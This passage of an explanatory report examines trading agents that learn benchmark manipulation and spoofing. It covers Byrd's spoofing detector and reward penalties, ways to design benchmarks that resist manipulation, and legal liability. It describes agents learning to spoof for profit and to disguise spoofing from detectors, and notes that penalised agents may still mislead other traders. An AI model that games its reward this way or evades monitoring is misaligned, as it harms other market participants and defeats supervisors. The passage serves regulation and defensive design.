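Selection is less likely to favour manipulation if the company's position often changes sign. An agent that always pushes the benchmark up gains when the company holds +40 contracts, loses when it holds −40, and pays the trading cost both times. But if the agents can see something that tracks the position, such as the day's customer orders, some may happen to push in the profitable direction each day, and selection can favour them. Hiding the position makes this less likely, although seeing it doesn't by itself give an agent a motive to manipulate.

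Bookkeeping can also give an agent an incentive to manipulate the benchmark. *Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective* (Mitra, 2019) reports that the main foreign-exchange benchmark also served to value banks' foreign holdings. If an agent's reward values its stock of 1,000 units at the day's benchmark, ψ is effectively 1,000, even though the firm holds no contracts.

Leaving out the position also causes problems for honest firms. An agent that hedges an option has to take the option into account, because without it a sensible hedge looks like a pointless risk. One compromise is to have a person or a separate program decide how much to buy, and to reward the agent only for buying that amount cheaply.

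Even then, the choice of benchmark matters. Suppose the agent has to buy Q units, and its score is Q times the benchmark minus what it paid. Q now has the role of ψ. If the benchmark is the VWAP of N units, overpaying by one dollar on one unit costs a dollar and adds only Q/N dollars to the score before that cost. Q/N is less than one because the agent's purchases are part of N. If the benchmark is the closing price, the agent could buy 950 of its 1,000 units early, then overpay by a dollar on the last 50 at the close. That would add 1,000 dollars to its score before subtracting the extra 50 dollars it paid.

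Dealers use the same two benchmarks, VWAP and the closing price, when they promise to sell shares to a client at a benchmark price. *Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf) gives conditions under which a guaranteed VWAP is the best contract for the client and dealer, but a contract at the closing price generally cannot be the best one.

### Penalising spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained an agent on trading profit alone, and it learned to spoof. Byrd then tested two ways of discouraging spoofing. The simulated market had 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who bought below their estimate of the asset's value and sold above it, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book.

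Byrd first needed a program that could recognise spoofing. Real market data are anonymous, so nobody can tell which orders came from the same trader. Byrd therefore wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, posted large bids just below the best bid, waited for the price to rise, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days, recorded every order and cancellation, and split each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. About 3 per cent of the 2.6 million sequences came from the spoofer.

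A neural network learned to tell these sequences from the rest. Its only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or sell side. It misclassified 37 of about 522,000 test sequences.

A version of the detector that saw only the pattern of orders and cancellations, without knowing which were purchases, made 574 mistakes, so the hand-written spoofer must have been very easy to distinguish from the other traders. This makes the detector's result less impressive, because a spoofer with a different pattern could be much harder to catch.

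The learning agent used Q-learning. It could buy immediately, leave a bid slightly below the market price, cancel or renew that bid, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. The detector's score, Θ, runs from 0 for normal trading to 1 for spoofing. Byrd used this score in two ways.

The first reduces the reward for a profitable trade:

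adjusted reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

A 1,000-dollar profit from a sequence with a score of 0.9 would earn a reward of only 100.

The second method, action reranking, applies before the agent acts. It adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, gets a score for the result, and multiplies the agent's estimate of that action's value by 1 − Θ. The agent then chooses at random, with better odds for actions that have higher adjusted values. (If an estimate is negative, this multiplication brings it closer to zero and makes a suspicious action more likely, so the method works as intended only when the agent expects to profit.)

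Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated days and tested it for another ten. These are the average daily results in dollars:

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result for each order-book trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot leave or cancel bids | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Free to spoof | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

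(The last column leaves out the fastest order-book trader, whose results Byrd lists separately.)

Both methods cut the detector's score by at least 90% and left the agent about a third of its profit. They also eliminated the unrestricted agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when its false bids were filled. Byrd concludes that the agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

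The losses of the other traders make this conclusion less certain. Under action reranking, each order-book trader lost 47 times as much as when the agent could not leave bids. The agent may have been spoofing less often, or in a way the detector missed. Its large bids may also have misled these traders even when it was willing to have them filled. Byrd's hand-written honest trader never left bids in the book, so the experiment has no honest trader with large resting bids to compare the agent with.

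The agent's profit is also a poor measure of the harm. Gains and losses in this market cancel out, and Byrd's figures imply that the ten order-book traders together lost about 7 million dollars a day to the unrestricted agent's spoofing. The agent received less than 1 per cent of that, and the other thousand traders got the rest.

The reward penalty is also rather weak. At the unrestricted agent's average score of 0.755, it would leave a daily profit of roughly $15,000, far more than the $405 available without spoofing. The penalty reduces the profit from spoofing but never turns it into a loss, so an agent that finds no better strategy still has a reason to spoof.

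A detector can also become a training opponent. Byrd describes earlier work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer learned to disguise its orders as ordinary market making while a detector learned to tell the two apart.

The later study by Cartea and colleagues suggests a check that market makers could run without a detector. A firm could measure how quickly orders trade at each level of imbalance and calculate whether its program's aversion to inventory falls in the range where spoofing is the best strategy. If so, the firm could raise the inventory penalty until it falls outside that range. This protects against the spoofing in their model, but an agent with a position elsewhere would need a new calculation because its reward would be different.

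### When the profit is in another market

Neither of Byrd's methods would have stopped the benchmark agent. Its purchases were real, so the record would show an eager buyer and no suspicious cancellations. Byrd's reward penalty applies only to profitable trades, but a benchmark manipulator loses money on its trades and profits from its contracts.

Extending the penalty to the contracts would not be enough. If a detector gave trader M's purchase in the earlier example a score of 0.9, M's net profit would fall from 30 dollars to 3, so M would still gain from making the purchase.

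A deduction that grows with the size of the push could work better. In the simple formula, each point of shift earns ψk, or 2 with 40 contracts, so a charge of more than 2 per point makes any push unprofitable. With 80 contracts, the charge would have to exceed 4, so whoever sets it needs to know the size of the outside position. The trading firm knows this, but an exchange that monitors a single order book usually doesn't. A charge high enough to cover any possible position would also penalize traders who raise their bids because they need the asset.

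Cross-market spoofing would leave more evidence in the order book, since it involves false orders. But Byrd's detector learned from sequences in which the spoofer posted bids, sold and then cancelled. If the spoofer sells in another market, the first market's record contains only the bids and cancellations. A supervisor would have to combine both records to see the whole pattern.

### Changing how the benchmark is calculated

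Duffie and Dworczak asked how much weight a benchmark should give each trade if some traders may be manipulating it. In their model, the administrator sees prices and quantities but cannot fine anyone. It chooses weights based on the size of each trade to make the benchmark as accurate as possible, allowing for how manipulators will respond.

The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) explains the results of a 2014 version of the research. Very small trades should have almost no weight in a benchmark, because a manipulator loses little money on them. Some oil traders, for example, were said to sell a little oil at a loss to bring down a published price, then buy shiploads at the lower price. The weight should rise with the size of the trade but level off for large trades, which may come from the traders with the most to gain from manipulation.

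Weights like these create a new problem if traders can split their orders. If a trade of 10 units gets a weight of 2 and a trade of 100 units gets a weight of 10, a manipulator could split the large trade into ten small ones and double its weight to 20. If very small trades count for almost nothing, a manipulator would instead combine them. Only weights proportional to size remove both incentives, and those weights produce a VWAP. Duffie and Dworczak show that a VWAP is the best unbiased linear benchmark when the administrator can't detect or deter splitting. In the published version, they also find that only one linear benchmark resists a certain kind of collusion between traders.

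That makes a VWAP the best choice under those conditions, but it still isn't safe from manipulation, since the agent Shearer and Rauterberg trained learned to manipulate one.

Duffie and Dworczak also find that eliminating manipulation is usually impossible and, even where it is possible, makes the benchmark less accurate than it could be. Suppose, for example, that individual trade prices typically miss the true value by 1,000 points, so the average of 25 trades typically misses by 200. If a manipulator shifts that average by 100 points, the combined error is √(200² + 100²), or about 224. This is still smaller than the error of about 316 in a benchmark that uses only ten trades by people with no reason to manipulate, although the manipulated benchmark's error favours one side of the contracts.

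A median resists some strategies better than a mean does. In a model by Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, the choice depends on what it costs to change a price. Suppose 25 prices are all equal, and a manipulator wants to raise the benchmark by 100 points. This table compares the cheapest way to do it:

| Cost of changing one price | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows with the square of the change, and is 1 for 100 points | Raise all 25 by 100, for 25 | Raise 13 by 100, for 13 |
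| A fee of 1, whatever the change | Raise one by 2,500, for 1 | Raise 13 by 100, for 13 |

The mean is harder to move than the median when large changes are disproportionately expensive, but the median is harder to move when each change has a fixed cost. With both kinds of cost, the best benchmark is often a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest prices before averaging the rest. Hernando-Veciana offers these cost differences as an explanation for why traditional benchmarks tend to be means and blockchain benchmarks tend to be medians.

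A median would probably also have reduced the effect of extreme bids in the benchmark market, but this is untested because the 2019 model used only a VWAP. The earlier purchase at 110,000, which raised the average by 400, would leave the median unchanged. A manipulator with less than half the volume can't push a volume-weighted median outside the range of other traders' prices, but it could still shift the median within that range or influence what others pay.

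Mitra reaches a VWAP-like benchmark by a different route. Suppose there are two trading periods, and the benchmark gives period i a weight β_i. A purchase moves the price less when outside volume u_i is high, so its effect on the benchmark is proportional to β_i/u_i. The manipulator buys in the period where this ratio is higher. With volumes of 100 and 300 and equal weights, the ratios are 0.005 and 0.0017, so it buys in the first period. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which match each period's share of the volume, make both ratios 0.0025 and halve the largest effect a purchase can have on the benchmark.

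Honest traders, however, find such a benchmark harder to match. If the weights are fixed in advance, a fund that wants to pay the benchmark price can divide its purchases according to them. With a VWAP, it has to guess how much everyone else will trade. Mitra therefore combines volume-based and fixed weights, in a mix that depends on how much the designer values resistance to manipulation and ease of matching.

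Jarrow and Li (2022) reach the opposite conclusion, that a VWAP encourages manipulation and an equally weighted average discourages it. In their model, one large trader deals in both the assets and the derivatives, and random changes in volume weights help make manipulation attractive. Part of the disagreement may come from the manipulator's own volume, which Mitra leaves out of the weights. If a manipulator buys 100 units in the first period of the example, that period's share of the volume rises from 25 to 40 per cent, so the distorted price counts for more in the VWAP. The 2019 model can't show which average is harder to manipulate, because every trade was for one unit and the two averages were identical.

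Lengthening the benchmark's window is simpler than changing its weights. The foreign-exchange benchmark's window was widened from one minute to five in 2015. If trading is spread evenly, that change cuts a purchase's effect on a VWAP to a fifth, so the outside position must be five times as large before direct overpayment is profitable. That is a big improvement, but outstanding contracts at the Houston gas hub covered more than 50 times the weekly trade behind the benchmark. *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) also warns that benchmarks based on trades assume there will always be enough of them. Even a long window may contain few trades when a market is quiet.

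### Who is responsible when nobody intended it?

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has said that reckless trading does not count as spoofing, so Byrd suggests that a program that accidentally learned to spoof might not break the rule. Hall (2026), in *Agentic AI and securities law*, argues that the problem is wider, because the law on manipulation assumes an actor who means to mislead the market. Applying it also requires establishing who decided what and why, which Hall argues is difficult when a program plans and acts without human direction at each step.

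Intent is particularly important in benchmark cases because the trades are real. A learning agent leaves no chat messages, but investigators could examine the reward, the training records and how the firm chose among versions of the agent. A reward that includes benchmark contracts would show that the agent stood to gain from moving the price, but not that anyone wanted it to. The oil refiner in the earlier example included its purchase contract in the reward for an ordinary commercial reason.

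Barr and his co-authors propose earlier supervision and rules based on conduct instead of intent. Deciding which conduct to prohibit is difficult. A ban on losing trades by anyone who holds benchmark contracts would catch many honest hedges. In benchmark cases, End and colleagues recommend looking at a trader's whole position and risk, and at the news, instead of individual trades. Someone who sells a currency aggressively may be responding to a central bank announcement.

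When a contract settles in cash, the direction of a trader's orders can help distinguish manipulation from hedging. A trader who gains from a higher benchmark would sell the asset to hedge but buy it to manipulate. Direction doesn't help in cases like the foreign-exchange one, because a bank that owes a customer euros has to buy them whether or not it wants to push up the rate.

Supervisors could also test an agent before a firm uses it. For example, they could have the firm train copies in the same simulated market with positions of +40, 0 and −40, and compare their bid prices. If the bids rise with the position, the agent has learned to push prices in the direction that benefits its position. This test doesn't require proof of intent, but a pass would mean little if the simulated traders behaved unlike real ones.

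The law already covers much of this conduct. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark as market manipulation, and that part of the definition doesn't mention intent. The EU's MiFID II requires algorithmic trading firms to have controls that prevent the use of their systems for market abuse. In the US, the CFTC can penalise a registered firm for poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to manipulate a price. Its general rule against manipulative schemes also covers recklessness, unlike its ban on spoofing. Published experiments have shown agents learning to manipulate benchmarks, so a firm that rewards an agent for gains on a position tied to a benchmark may find it harder to call such manipulation unforeseeable.

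The supervision duty still leaves a gap because it applies to firms registered with the CFTC, and a refiner trading for itself may not be registered. A 2023 US bill, the FAIRR Act, would have closed part of this gap by making anyone who deploys AI liable for the harm unless they had taken reasonable preventive steps, according to the NYU Journal of Law & Business. The bill did not become law, and courts would have had to decide what counts as reasonable. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require a set of detectors as evidence of good faith, but the losses in Byrd's experiment suggest that a low detector score should not be enough to show it.

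In July 2026, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still developing their approaches to AI, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to work out the rules case by case, as they did with crypto. The brokerage Robinhood now lets AI agents trade in customers' accounts, so the people responsible for an agent may include retail investors with no compliance department.
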